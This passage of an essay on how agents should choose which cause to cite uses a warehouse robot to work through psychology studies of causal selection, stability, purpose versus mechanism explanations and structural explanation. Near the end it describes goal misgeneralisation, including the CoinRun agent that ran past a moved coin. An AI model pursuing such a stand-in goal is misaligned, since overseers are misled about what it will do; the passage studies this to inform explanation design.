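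If p is simply the frequency, the pallet has a p of 0.1, a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.99, since a pallet leads to a detour whenever the navigation works. Its strength is 0.9 + 0.099, or about 1.00. Working navigation has a p of 0.99 and a sufficiency of only 0.1, because it leads to a detour only when there is a pallet. Its strength is 0.01 + 0.099, or about 0.11, so the robot should mention the pallet.

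The formula reverses its preference for rare causes when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose a forklift also blocks the aisle, which happens on 1 trip in 50. Neither obstacle is necessary, so the first term is zero, leaving about 0.10 for the pallet and 0.02 for the forklift. The robot should now mention the pallet, the more common obstacle.

Tobias Gerstenberg and Icard tested both predictions in 2020 with animations in which two balls could knock a third through a gate. Each ball first had to pass a blocker, and one blocker stopped its ball more often than the other. According to Woodward, when the third ball needed both hits, participants overwhelmingly said it went through because of the ball that was usually blocked. When one hit was enough, they named the ball that usually got past.

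In another condition, the third ball needed to be hit by both other balls, but both were blocked. Either block alone was enough to keep the third ball out, so the formula favours the more common one. Participants chose each about half the time. This result matters for agents because people often ask why something did not happen, such as why a delivery never arrived.

### Correlation across imagined alternatives

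In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) propose a different score. They suggest that people imagine many ways the situation could have gone and judge how strongly the cause and effect correlate across them.

The pallet and the state of the navigation are independent, so 1,000 of the robot's trips divide as follows on average.

| Condition | Detour | No detour |
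|---|---|---|
| Pallet in the short aisle | 99 | 1 |
| No pallet | 0 | 900 |
| Navigation working | 99 | 891 |
| Navigation broken | 0 | 10 |

The robot detours on 99 of the 100 trips with a pallet and on none of the others, so the pallet raises the rate of detours by 0.99. Working navigation raises it by 99/990, or 0.10. The correlation is each difference multiplied by the standard deviation of the cause and divided by that of the effect. The standard deviations are 0.300 for the pallet, 0.099 for the navigation and 0.299 for the detour, which gives correlations of about 0.99 for the pallet and 0.03 for the navigation. The correlation for navigation is so low partly because navigation almost always works, so it varies too little to account for much of the variation in detours.

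This calculation simplifies the published model, in which people's imagined alternatives stay close to what actually happened. For each condition, the model copies the actual state with probability *s* and otherwise draws a state according to its usual frequency. An *s* of 0.73 best fitted Quillien and Lucas's experiments. With that value, the pallet is present in about 76% of the imagined trips rather than 10%, and the correlations become 0.99 and 0.09, which leaves their order unchanged.

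In other cases, staying close to the actual events changes how the causes rank, and Quillien and Lucas used such cases to test their model. Participants learned a game in which a player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins with at least two coloured balls. Each urn held 20 balls, of which 1 was coloured in the first urn, 10 in the second and 19 in the third. One group saw a player draw three coloured balls, then rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that he had won because of each draw. The second urn received the highest average rating, 6.52, compared with 5.52 for the first and 5.12 for the third. In many of the imagined rounds, the player draws a coloured ball from the third urn but not from the first, so the draw from the second urn decides whether he wins.

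Another group saw a player win with coloured balls from the first two urns and a black ball from the third. They rated the first urn 7.65 and the second 6.36. The urns had not changed, so frequency alone cannot explain why the order reversed. Each result comes from nearly 200 people, after Quillien and Lucas excluded those who misunderstood the game or its probabilities. Icard and colleagues' formula, as Quillien and Lucas applied it, wrongly ranked the third urn first in the original version.

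Woodward thinks a simpler rule explains both results. The rule is to take the most likely combination of draws that would have been enough to win, then choose the less likely draw in it. With three coloured balls, that combination is the draws from the second and third urns, and the draw from the second is the less likely of the two.

But Woodward's rule fails in another experiment by Quillien and Lucas, which he does not discuss. To win, a player needed an orange ball and at least one purple ball. The orange urn yielded an orange ball 95% of the time, and the two purple urns yielded purple balls 90% and 5% of the time. When the player drew a coloured ball from every urn, Woodward's rule picks the likelier purple urn, because 90% is less than 95%. The 291 participants instead rated the orange urn highest, at 7.44, and the likelier purple urn at 6.17. This fits the idea that people imagine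 alternatives close to the actual round, since a player who drew two purple balls would still have won with only one of them.

Across all conditions of the same experiment, however, average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the predictions of Icard and colleagues' formula and at only 0.80 with those of Quillien and Lucas's correlation model. Newer work has not settled which model is best. In *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026), a model called the Exogenous Sampler only matched the leading models on a more realistic problem. A designer can trust these scores when they are as far apart as 0.99 and 0.03, but shouldn't use small differences to decide what an agent mentions.

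### Changing the question

The site rule has had no score so far because it applies on every trip at this site and so can't correlate with anything there. People seem to reason similarly. Woodward cites experiments by Cheng and Laura Novick in which participants did not regard a factor that was always present as a cause.

Now suppose the supervisor asks why the robot made a detour rather than waiting for someone to move the pallet. To answer, we need cases in which a robot does wait. Imagine a second warehouse with the same robots and pallets but no rule. At each site, the robots make 1,000 trips and meet 100 pallets. At the first site, they detour 99 times and return to the depot once because the navigation has failed. At the second, they wait all 100 times. The supervisor asked about detouring rather than waiting, so we count only the 99 detours and the 100 waits.

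| Cause | Why did the robot detour? | Why did it detour rather than wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Pallet | 0.99 | No score: present every time |
| Working navigation | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Site rule | No score: present every time | 1.00 |

The rule was in force every time the robot detoured and never when it waited, so it correlates perfectly with detouring. A pallet was present in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The robot should now answer that robots may not wait in the aisles here.

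Leaving out the other trips adds a step to Quillien and Lucas's model. Their participants judged why a player won, and the only stated alternative was losing. But an agent needs some such step, because if it calculates scores before it knows the contrast, it may answer a different question from the one it was asked.

### Causes that hold across conditions

Correlation measures how much a cause matters on average, which can hide large differences between cases. Woodward calls a causal relationship stable to the extent that it holds across a range of background conditions, especially normal or important ones. Lewis had earlier called this "insensitivity".

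In *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018) varied stability while keeping average strength almost constant. In their first experiment, 182 American adults played scientists on an invented planet. One task was to find out whether eating yona plants gave lizard-like animals called zelmos sore antennas. In a study of 400 zelmos, half ate the plants. Half of each group happened to drink salty water, and the rest drank fresh water.

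In the stable version, eating the plants raised the rate of sore antennas by a little under 0.4 whether the zelmos drank salty or fresh water. In the unstable version, it raised the rate by 0.83 in zelmos that drank salty water and by 0.01 in those that drank fresh water. The overall increase was about 0.4 in both versions. Participants then rated statements that the plants caused or explained sore antennas, either in zelmos generally or in one animal whose drinking water they did not know. They were more willing to agree when the relationship was stable.

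This finding is a problem for any score that only averages over background conditions, including Quillien and Lucas's, because such a score gives the two versions nearly the same number. The comparison is not entirely fair to Quillien and Lucas, whose model concerns people who already know how a system works, while Vasilyeva and colleagues' participants had to learn it from tables. Still, Explanation for Export would lead us to expect the finding, because a stable relationship is more likely to hold in the next case. In a third experiment, Vasilyeva and colleagues found evidence that people also see stable relationships as better guides to action. The preference may develop during childhood. In *It Depends*, Vasilyeva, Murphy and colleagues studied 141 children aged four to seven and report that the children's reliance on stability shifted with age.

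At the first warehouse, a pallet leads to a detour 99 times out of 100, but at the second it never does, because the robots wait. A supervisor who works only at the first can safely rely on the explanation "there was a pallet". If she is about to move to the second, the robot should mention the rule too, or she will expect detours that never happen.

### What the listener can use

Harding and colleagues put the listener at the centre of their theory. They measure how good an explanation is by how much it improves the listener's decisions:

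goodness = expected reward after hearing the explanation − expected reward without it

In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, a neighbor whose roof is also thatched, asks why. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them can cause fires. As far as he knows, the cause could be the thatch alone, the drought alone, both together or either one. In fact, the fire needed both. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because of the drought" are equally true, and each rules out one of Bob's four possibilities.

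But Bob is deciding whether to replace his roof. If he keeps it, he loses 1 point if thatch can cause fires and gains 1 point if it can't. Replacing it scores 0. After hearing about the thatch, he expects to lose 1 point by keeping the roof. After hearing about the drought, he expects to lose only a third of a point, because the drought might have been enough by itself. So telling him about the thatch is more useful. The example is less decisive than it looks, because replacing the roof is the better choice either way. The thatch explanation is more useful only if Bob sometimes makes the worse choice, and is less likely to do so when the difference in expected points is larger.

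Often the speaker does not know what the listener has to decide. Harding and colleagues then suppose that the listener will face similar situations and must pick one condition to change, scoring a point whenever the change alters the outcome. Adding or removing a pallet alters the robot's route whenever the navigation works, which is 99% of the time. Breaking or fixing the navigation alters the route only when there is a pallet, which is 10% of the time. These are the differences of 0.99 and 0.10 from the trip counts, so a speaker who wants to be generally useful will mention the pallet. When either of two causes is enough, the same reasoning favours the more common one. Harding and colleagues thus derive the main findings about abnormal causes from the aim of being helpful, without assuming that people prefer abnormality for its own sake.

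Their theory also explains why speakers usually leave out what the listener knows. If Bob is also thinking of moving somewhere wetter, the thatch and the drought are equally worth mentioning. Once he knows that drought causes fires, only mentioning the thatch can improve his decisions.

Sometimes, though, an explanation should include a cause the listener already knows. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and finds him annoyed. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason and wonders whether the birthday is another. If a friend says "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday is not a reason, since she would have mentioned it. Likewise, a supervisor who can see the pallet may be asking whether anything else went wrong. If so, the robot should answer that the pallet was the only problem.

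Listeners draw conclusions from a speaker's choice of cause. In two experiments, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022, *Inference from explanation*) found that participants who knew how the causes combined could infer from an explanation whether the cause it named was normal. Participants who knew whether the cause was normal inferred how the causes combined. Both results held for rare events and for broken rules. So if the robot names a pallet as the cause, the supervisor may conclude that pallets seldom stand there, or that somebody left one where it should not be. A designer should check that such conclusions would be true.

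### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts agree about the pallet because it is rare, correlates strongly with the detour and is something a supervisor can move. They disagree when a cause is rare but unstable. Woodward gives the example of a malnourished person who dies of an infection. Many infections could have killed her, each rare, but none would have if she had been well fed. Icard and colleagues' formula picks out the infection, since malnutrition is more common. Someone who wants to prevent such deaths should pick out the malnutrition, because treating it protects against all of the infections.

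Woodward expects a doctor completing a death certificate to name the infection and a public health researcher to name malnutrition. He thinks the researcher has the better case, but he knows of no experiment on which cause people choose in such situations. The zelmo experiment does not answer this question, because half the animals ate the plants in both versions, so the cause was equally common whether or not it was stable.

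The accounts also disagree about common violations of a rule. If professors take pens every day despite the ban, their behaviour is abnormal by the rule but normal by frequency. In the version of the pen story that Knobe and Ben Fraser published in 2008, the professors usually take pens, just as the staff do. Participants still blamed the professor, so a score based only on how often things happen leaves out something that matters to people. The story does not test the two kinds of abnormality directly against each other, which would require pairing a common violation with a rare but permitted act, such as a member of staff taking a pen for the first time in years.

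People may also want different things from a causal judgement. Kirfel and Gerstenberg, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, suggest that such judgements could help people find good places to intervene, learn how the world works or assign blame, and they hope to find a single function behind them all. In a reply, the philosopher David Danks doubts that there is only one. If he is right, no formula will suit every listener. A manager investigating a breach of the rules needs to hear who left the pallet in the aisle, even if people leave pallets there every day, while an engineer who wants fewer detours needs to hear what usually blocks it.

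### True causes that do not help

An agent can name a real cause and still choose the wrong one to mention. Suppose the robot says that it took the long aisle because its navigation was working. This is true, since it couldn't have found the detour otherwise. But a supervisor who therefore expects a detour whenever the navigation works will be wrong on 891 of the next 990 trips when it does, whereas if she expects one whenever there is a pallet, she will be wrong on 1 trip in 100.

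The robot can also describe the right cause too narrowly. Harding and colleagues discuss a pigeon that has been trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet target. It is true that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, but somebody who hears that explanation may not expect it to peck at a crimson one. Similarly, a supervisor who is told that the robot took a detour because of pallets may ban pallets from the short aisle and then be surprised when a stack of crates causes another detour. If the robot goes round anything that blocks its way, it should say that something was blocking the aisle.

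Finally, the robot can stop too early in the chain of causes. Suppose a lorry arrives before the storeroom opens each morning, and its driver leaves the pallets in the short aisle. If the robot mentions only the pallet in its way, the supervisor moves it, but there is another the next morning. To stop the detours, she needs to know about the lorry so she can ask the driver to come later. Research on diagnosis gives some indirect support for going further back. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva describe experiments by Michael Pacer and Lombrozo in which people preferred explanations that left fewer causes unexplained, even if they named more causes in total. The support is indirect because participants were working out which diseases a patient had, not choosing which known causes to mention.

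## Choosing between purpose and mechanism

Suppose the warehouse robot's makers have checked that punctuality is a genuine purpose of its detour. They can explain the detour either by that purpose or by the scanner and navigation software that produced it. Both explanations are true and both cite causes, but a listener can use them for different things.

### Stances and modes of construal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a strategy for interpreting a thing's behaviour a stance. Someone who takes the physical stance towards an alarm clock predicts what it will do from its components and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the clock works as designed, so she can predict that pressing certain buttons tonight will make it sound at seven without knowing what is inside.

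Frank Keil brought a similar idea into psychology. He argued that even young children have several "modes of construal", including a mechanical one and a functional one. In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe a mode of construal as a kind of template that determines what sort of fact a person looks for. She needs other knowledge to find that fact. To work out what a fawn's white spots are for, for example, she must know something about predators and sunlit forest floors.

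Which stance is better depends on the question. Lombrozo (2009), in *Explanation and categorization*, gives the example of a computer. The design stance is good for predicting what happens when someone presses the power button, but the physical stance is better for predicting what happens if the computer runs in a magnetic field. The design stance assumes that the thing is working properly, so it helps least when something has broken.

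### Romeo and the iron filings

In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. Romeo moves towards Juliet as directly as the filings move towards the magnet. If a card blocks the filings, they press against it and stay there, but if a wall blocks Romeo, he climbs it or finds a way round. Romeo's goal is fixed, James wrote, while "the path may be modified indefinitely". Fritz Heider later called this property equifinality, meaning that the same outcome would follow even if the means were different.

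Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld use the comparison to argue that functional understanding is largely independent of mechanism. "He went that way to reach Juliet" describes a relationship between a goal and an outcome that would hold for many different routes, while an explanation in terms of Romeo's muscles describes only the route he took. The same is true to a lesser degree of artifacts. Many alarm clocks switch to a battery if the power fails, and clocks with quite different mechanisms all wake their owners.

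Research with infants suggests that people expect this flexibility from an early age. Amanda Woodward and her colleagues found that infants who see an arm movement as a reach for a particular goal expect the next reach to have the same goal, even if the arm has to move in a different direction. György Gergely and colleagues found that 12-month-olds expect an agent to take the most efficient path to its goal.

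Thinking about functions may also hide gaps in a person's knowledge. People overestimate how well they understand the workings of helicopters and flush toilets, an error that Leonid Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. One suggestion is that they mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it does it. Adam Alter and colleagues found that the illusion grew when people thought more abstractly. This evidence is indirect, because abstract thinking is associated with thinking about functions but not identical to it. Still, an engineer who has heard only what a robot's software is for may overestimate how well she understands it.

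### Two theses about understanding

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld distinguish two claims about how deeply mechanistic and functional understanding differ. Under their weak differentiation thesis, the two are about importantly different things. Under the strong differentiation thesis, they are different kinds of understanding, in which the mind relates to the world in different ways.

Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld think the evidence supports the weak thesis but doesn't establish the strong one. Mechanisms and functions are different facts, they support different inferences, and functional explanations may feel more intuitively satisfying. But knowing statistics also supports different inferences from knowing geometry, and nobody concludes that these are two kinds of knowing. They also explain why these two sorts of fact deserve special attention when a person could single out any subset of an event's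 causes. Under the right circumstances, immediate causes and goals identify unusually stable relationships.

They offer two tentative arguments for the strong thesis. One is that a function supplies a standard and a point of view, whereas a causal process considered without any goal cannot go well or badly. Once we know that an alarm clock is for waking its owner, we can judge whether it worked well. A fawn's camouflage is good from the fawn's point of view but not from a mountain lion's.

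The other argument is that functional understanding requires knowing fewer facts. A person may be satisfied that her clock beeped because it was designed to, without ever learning whether its parts are electronic or pneumatic. For a mechanistic explanation, she needs to know something about how the clock produced the beep.

Neither argument is conclusive. A defender of the weak thesis could reply that understanding a function includes understanding the standard. The difference in detail may also be a matter of degree, since mechanistic explanations leave out a great deal too. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld acknowledge that parts of their case rest on untested empirical claims.

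A designer needs only the weak thesis to conclude that one kind of explanation can't replace the other. The point about standards is useful even if the strong thesis is false. A supervisor who hears that the robot took the long aisle to deliver on time can see that a late arrival would be a failure, which she couldn't work out from hearing only that the scanner detected a pallet.

### Dependence and physical connection

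If thinking about purposes draws attention away from mechanisms, it might also change what people count as a cause. The counterfactual test is a dependence theory of causation, while rival transference theories require a physical connection between cause and effect. Lombrozo (2010) proposed in *Causal–explanatory pluralism* that people use both ideas, and give physical connection less weight when they think about goals or functions.

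To separate the two ideas, she used a pattern that philosophers call double prevention. One of her stories goes like this:

1. Alice throws a juggling ball towards the "on" button of a stereo.
2. Bob starts to pull out the power cord. If he succeeds, Alice's ball can't start the music.
3. Carol steps on the cord, which prevents Bob from unplugging the stereo.
4. The ball hits the button and the music starts.

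A dependence theory counts both Alice and Carol as causes, because the music would not have started if either had been absent. A transference theory counts only Alice, because only her ball transfers force to the stereo. Carol prevents Bob from preventing the music.

In the first experiment, 64 students and other people from Berkeley read this story or a similar one about an order for pens. In some versions both characters acted deliberately to bring about the result, and in others both acted by accident. Participants rated on a 6-point scale how appropriate it was to say that each character had caused the outcome. They gave the two characters similar ratings when both acted deliberately, but rated the character with the physical connection reliably higher when both acted by accident. Each of these comparisons involved only 16 people.

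Perhaps Carol's wish for music simply made her more noticeable. To test this, Lombrozo gave 239 people recruited online either the deliberate version or one in which both women still want the music to start, but each does her part by accident. Alice is so nervous about throwing the ball that she drops it, and it happens to fly towards the button. Carol loses her balance and lands on the cord. Participants found the purpose a worse explanation in the accidental version, as Lombrozo intended. The gap between the two characters' ratings was 0.35 points in the deliberate version (4.94 against 4.59) and about 0.87 in the accidental one.

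This suggests that intention alone was not enough, and that the goal also had to be able to explain the action. But almost all of the change came from the pen story, where the gap grew from 0.10 to 1.08. In the stereo story, the gap was 0.60 in one version and 0.64 in the other.

Lombrozo also used late preemption, the pattern in the example of Suzy and Billy's rocks. It is meant to show the reverse, a physical connection without dependence. Alice and Carol both throw balls at the button, and Alice's arrives just before Carol's. The 64 participants gave Alice a causal rating of 5.61 and Carol 2.28, and Carol's rating did not reliably rise when she threw deliberately. So intention doesn't raise the rating of every marginal cause.

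However, this result does not show that people ignore dependence. When Lombrozo asked 32 other people about the same stories, 20 thought it appropriate to say that the outcome depended on the first character. People evidently have a richer idea of dependence than the simple counterfactual test captures.

The last experiment replaced intentions with functions. Its 192 participants read about artifacts or living things, such as a shrimp that eats three kinds of plankton. The first kind contains a chemical that makes the shrimp's skin reflect ultraviolet light. The second would neutralise that chemical, but the third blocks the second. Half the participants also learned that reflecting the light regulates the shrimp's temperature, and that the shrimp evolved to eat the first and third kinds for this reason. Learning about the function raised participants' rating of the third kind, the double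 preventer, but not their rating of the first.

Even so, participants who knew the function still rated the physically connected cause higher. Functions reduced the effect of physical connection on ratings, whereas intentions in the first experiment left no reliable sign of that effect. Some participants may also have lost track of the chemistry, since participants correctly answered only 77% of the true-or-false questions about the particular case.

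The double-prevention results suggest that people who could explain an event by a goal or function relied mainly on dependence, while those who could explain it only by a mechanism relied on both dependence and physical connection.

### Exportable dependence

Lombrozo then asked whether a single principle could explain the whole pattern. Her exportable dependence theory extends Explanation for Export from explanations to causal claims. According to the theory, every effect depends on its causes, but people prefer causes whose connection to the effect would also hold in other situations.

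Physical contact, intentions and functions all make a connection more likely to hold. A ball flying at a button will usually start the music, whereas Carol's foot matters only if somebody is pulling the cord. But if Carol wants music, she can respond to whatever Bob does, which makes her connection to the music more robust. A function should help less than an intention because evolution or a designer fixes the arrangement in advance, so the shrimp can't adjust its chemistry to an unforeseen problem as Carol can adjust her plans. This prediction matches the weaker effect in the last experiment.

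The theory might remove the need to suppose that people have two concepts of causation. They could apply one test, exportability, to different variables. When Carol acts deliberately, they would apply it to her wishes, and when she stumbles, they would apply it to the movement of her foot. Lombrozo leaves open the possibility that people have two concepts that serve the same end. Her experiments can't show which view is right, and she proposed the theory after seeing the results.

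Double prevention is common in software. Suppose an automatic update is about to restart the robot mid-trip, and a safeguard blocks the update. The delivery depends on the safeguard, even though the safeguard doesn't move the robot. If people treat software as they treated the shrimp, they will be more willing to call the safeguard a cause when they know what it is for. An engineer who wants colleagues to understand why a delivery succeeded could therefore say that the safeguard blocks updates so that trips can finish. Lombrozo's participants judged people, animals and simple artifacts, so applying her findings to software is an inference.

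### How an explanation changes later judgements

The kind of explanation people give also affects how they classify things. In her 2009 study, Lombrozo told 96 students about a flower called a holing. Compounds in its stem usually cause it to bend over, and bending lets its pollen brush onto passing field mice. The students explained why holings bend, then estimated how likely each of two flowers was to be a holing. One flower had the compounds but did not bend, and the other bent without the compounds.

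Students who had given a mechanistic explanation of the holing, or of one of seven similar invented examples, rated the item with the underlying cause 14 percentage points more likely to belong to the category. Those who had mentioned a function rated it 15 points less likely. But students may have explained bending by its function because they already thought it was important.

A second experiment, with 192 students, addressed this by prompting half of them to think of a purpose. Unprompted students favoured the item with the cause by 15 points, while prompted students favoured the other item by 1 point. So the prompt removed the preference for the underlying cause but did not clearly reverse it. The effect is still notable because nobody had told these students that bending served any purpose.

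Explanations also guide predictions about new cases. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe a 2014 study in which Lombrozo and Nicholas Gwynne told participants about speckled plants called narps. A gene causes the speckles, which attract butterflies that pollinate the plant. Participants explained the speckles and then learned about two other speckled plants, one with the same gene and one that attracted butterflies in the same way. They were asked which of these plants would have high-contrast speckles if narps did.

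Participants who had explained the speckles by their function were more willing than others to extend the property to the plant with the same function. In a second experiment, Lombrozo and Gwynne supplied the explanations themselves. Participants who read functional explanations rated items with a shared function 6.07 out of 9 on average, compared with 5.69 for those who read mechanistic ones. The kind of explanation made no reliable difference to ratings of items with a shared mechanism. All the participants knew the same facts, so the explanation had a small effect beyond the information it contained.

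A supervisor might generalise about robots in the same way. If she hears that the robot took the long aisle to deliver on time, she may expect similar detours from other delivery robots, whatever their software. If she hears about the scanner and the navigation software, she may expect detours mainly from machines with the same parts, such as a floor-cleaning robot from the same manufacturer. Which expectation is right depends on the robots, so the makers should consider what she will infer from each explanation.

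### What the listener has to do next

People also judge an explanation's quality partly by what they need it for. Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) tested this in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* by varying the listener's task while keeping the facts and the question the same.

In their first experiment, 412 participants read about invented organisms and objects. One was the glenta, a microorganism that rises to the ocean's surface by day. Light-seeking receptors control its movement, and rising helps it replenish its oxygen. Participants rated explanations from 1 to 9, knowing they would then predict whether something new had the same property. Some would base the prediction on whether the new thing shared the cause, and others on whether it shared the function.

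In the second experiment, 496 participants played a museum assistant who had to find out either what produces the exhibits' features or what those features are for. This time the question stated the contrast case, as in "Why does this refrigerator lower its temperature (as opposed to not lowering it)?"

| Listener's task | Rating of mechanistic explanations | Rating of functional explanations |
|---|---|---|
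| Predict from a shared cause | 7.44 | 6.57 |
| Predict from a shared function | 6.64 | 7.49 |
| Find out what produces a feature | 7.29 | 6.90 |
| Find out what a feature is for | 6.19 | 7.52 |

In both experiments, participants rated each kind of explanation higher when it suited their task. Vasilyeva and colleagues fixed the contrast case in the second experiment, so changing it can't be the only way the task affects ratings. The differences are modest, about one point or less. The second experiment excluded 317 people who failed a memory check, so its results may describe unusually attentive readers.

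A third experiment, with 246 participants, tested whether a feature had to be useful or only prominent to affect how people rated explanations. Some participants played a guessing game in which they learned that either causes or functions were better clues. Others played a shopping game that drew their attention to causes or functions without making them useful. After the guessing game, people who had learned that causes were useful rated mechanistic explanations 7.97, compared with 6.78 among those who had learned that functions were useful. After the shopping game, it made little difference which feature had been prominent. Ratings of functional explanations barely changed with what people had learned in the guessing game, at 6.13 when functions were useful and 5.95 when causes were. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that usefulness affects ratings of mechanistic explanations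 than of functional ones.

An agent should choose the kind of explanation that suits what the listener is trying to do, and ask if it doesn't know.

### Explanations of self-driving cars

The studies so far concern people, organisms and simple objects. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied how people explain a complex machine that makes decisions. They made short animations of 14 traffic scenes, such as one in which a car turns right, slows down and stops for pedestrians. In the first study, 54 Americans explained the car's behaviour in writing. Half read that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car.

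Each participant described each scene and responded to three other prompts about it. For the purpose prompt, they explained why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal. For the mechanism prompt, they explained how the scene had influenced the car. For the last prompt, which Gyevnar and colleagues call counterfactual, they suggested changes to the scene that would make the car act differently. In the second study, 382 other people rated the explanations, but not the descriptions, for qualities such as detail and completeness, and for how far each one concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions.

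Dennett's third stance, the intentional stance, treats a thing as having beliefs and desires, and many participants wrote as though they had adopted it. Even when Gyevnar and colleagues asked only for a description, 38% of responses contained phrases such as "wait to" or "in order to". People rated an explanation more highly the more it seemed to concern the car's goals, and this was the best predictor of perceived quality among the features the researchers measured.

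That finding does not show that purposes make better explanations than mechanisms. Responses to the purpose and mechanism prompts outscored responses to the counterfactual prompt by nearly the same margin. The same people also rated both goals and quality, so someone who liked an explanation may have been generous on both scales. And 73% of the explanations mixed at least two kinds, which makes it hard to attribute the quality ratings to any one kind.

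The poor results for counterfactual explanations also need qualifying, because the prompt specified counterfactuals that change the cause, such as "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped." A counterfactual that changes the action can reveal its purpose, as in "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians." In earlier research on a simple program that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne found that people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with mechanistic ones. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people may want different explanations from a system complex enough to seem like an agent.

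They found no difference in ratings between explanations written about a self-driving car and those written about an ordinary one, and conclude that there is no penalty for explaining a machine by its purposes. But only the writers read different descriptions of the car. The raters were always asked about a self-driving car, so the study does not show whether listeners judge the same purpose differently when they believe a human is driving.

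The study's relevance to the warehouse robot is limited in two further ways. Most participants could drive, and Gyevnar and colleagues say that people might prefer other kinds of explanation in less familiar settings, such as warehouse management. The researchers measured satisfaction and trust, not whether an explanation helped anyone predict what the car would do next.

### A rule for choosing

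These findings suggest choosing an explanation based on the listener's task. Nobody has tested the following rule on robots, but research on people gives some support to each part.

| Task | Kind of explanation | What to say about the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the robot while it works normally | Purpose, with its limits | It went round the pallet to deliver on time, and it can use either aisle |
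| Find a fault | Mechanism | The scanner reported an obstacle 1.2 metres wide, and the software ruled out the short aisle |
| Assign responsibility | Mechanism, and the people whose choices mattered | Someone left a pallet in the aisle, and the developers had rewarded punctuality |

An explanation that states a purpose lets people predict behavior with little detail. The supervisor can plan her morning without knowing how the scanner works. Unlike a mechanistic explanation, this one will remain true if engineers replace the scanner with a camera.

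Purposes are much less useful for finding faults. Suppose the robot takes the long aisle when the short one is clear. The explanation "to deliver on time" gives an engineer nothing to inspect. If she learns that the scanner registered an obstacle where there was none, she can check whether its lens is dirty. She still needs to know the robot's purpose to recognise the detour as a fault.

The choice between purpose and mechanism needs the most care when responsibility is at issue. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after an accident, a company could describe a machine's purposes to draw attention away from the people who designed it, and that designers might do the same without meaning to. Lombrozo's first experiment on double prevention gives some reason to take the warning seriously. When only one of the two characters acted deliberately, participants tended to rate that character as the more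 appropriate cause.

If the robot scrapes a shelf while turning into the long aisle, its report might say that it was trying to deliver on time and that a worker had carelessly left a pallet in the way. In that account, only the robot has a goal, so a manager may blame it and investigate no further. But she needs to know who left the pallet, who decided how much to reward punctuality, and whether anyone had tested that turn.

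### When a purpose promises too much

A purpose is useful for prediction because it is flexible, but that flexibility is also its main danger. A supervisor who hears only the purpose may expect the robot to get past obstacles that it can't, as with the parked forklift.

Suppose a pallet blocks the short aisle on 100 trips, and on 10 of them another pallet blocks the long aisle. On those 10 trips the robot returns to the depot, because the third route, through the packing hall, isn't on its map. If the supervisor knows only the robot's purpose, she will expect it to use the hall and will be wrong all 10 times. If she knows that it takes whichever of the two aisles is clear and otherwise goes back, she can predict all 100 trips, as long as its navigation works. This is why the rule adds limits to the purpose.

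A more serious problem arises when the agent has learned to pursue a stand-in for its intended goal. The robot might, for example, have learned to head for a yellow lamp that hung over the delivery bay throughout its training. As long as the lamp stays there, the robot behaves exactly like one that is trying to reach the bay. If someone moves the lamp to the canteen, the robot takes its parcels there.

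Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a real case in 2022. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin at the far end of each level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level.

The check on training described earlier would not catch this mistake. The program learned to run to the end because doing so led to the coin, so getting the coin satisfies Wright's conditions as a purpose of its behaviour. Although that purpose explains how the behaviour arose, it wrongly predicts what the program will do once the coin moves. The robot's makers have to separate the lamp from the bay and watch where the robot goes to find out which goal guides it now. If it follows the lamp, they should tell the supervisor that it drives to the yellow lamp. This explanation is less satisfying than saying that the robot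 is trying to deliver her parcels, but she will know from it not to let anyone move the lamp.

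## Explaining behaviour by the situation rather than the agent

Explanations that cite a purpose or a mechanism attribute the warehouse robot's detour to something about the robot. A structural explanation instead attributes it to a constraint on the robot's position in a larger system, such as the site rule against waiting in aisles.

### Positions and their occupants

In 1981 the philosopher Alan Garfinkel gave the example of a teacher who decides in advance to award one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. The quality of her exam doesn't fully explain her grade, because several students could have written original and thoughtful exams, but only one could get an A. Mary got it because hers was the best in the class.

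Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, adds an example in which she puts a treat inside a ball and throws it for her dog, and the ball rolls down a hill into a gully. One could explain where the treat ended up by tracing its path through the air and down the slope, but it is easier to say that the treat was in a ball that rolled into the gully. This explanation would still hold if the wind had been stronger or the throw had been higher. The kind of treat, bacon or beef, makes no difference, but the ball's roundness matters because a treat inside a cube would probably not have reached the gully.

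Haslanger distinguishes a position in a structure from whoever occupies it. The tighter the constraints on a position, the less the occupant's own features matter. In Garfinkel's example, the grading curve explains why exactly one student in the class got an A, and would do so whoever had enrolled, but only a fact about Mary can explain why she was the one who got it.

Haslanger's main social example, which draws on Susan Okin and Ann Cudd, is a couple called Lisa and Larry. They are equally talented, educated and experienced, and neither has any prejudice about who should look after children. They have a baby and can't afford decent childcare. Women in their community earn on average 75% of what men earn, so it makes sense for Lisa to give up her job. As other couples reason the same way, employers come to expect women to leave and keep the better-paid jobs for men, which maintains the wage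 gap for the next couple. Explaining Lisa's decision only by her wish to do what was best for her family would leave out the lack of affordable childcare, the wage gap and the way decisions like hers help maintain that gap.

### Is a structure a cause?

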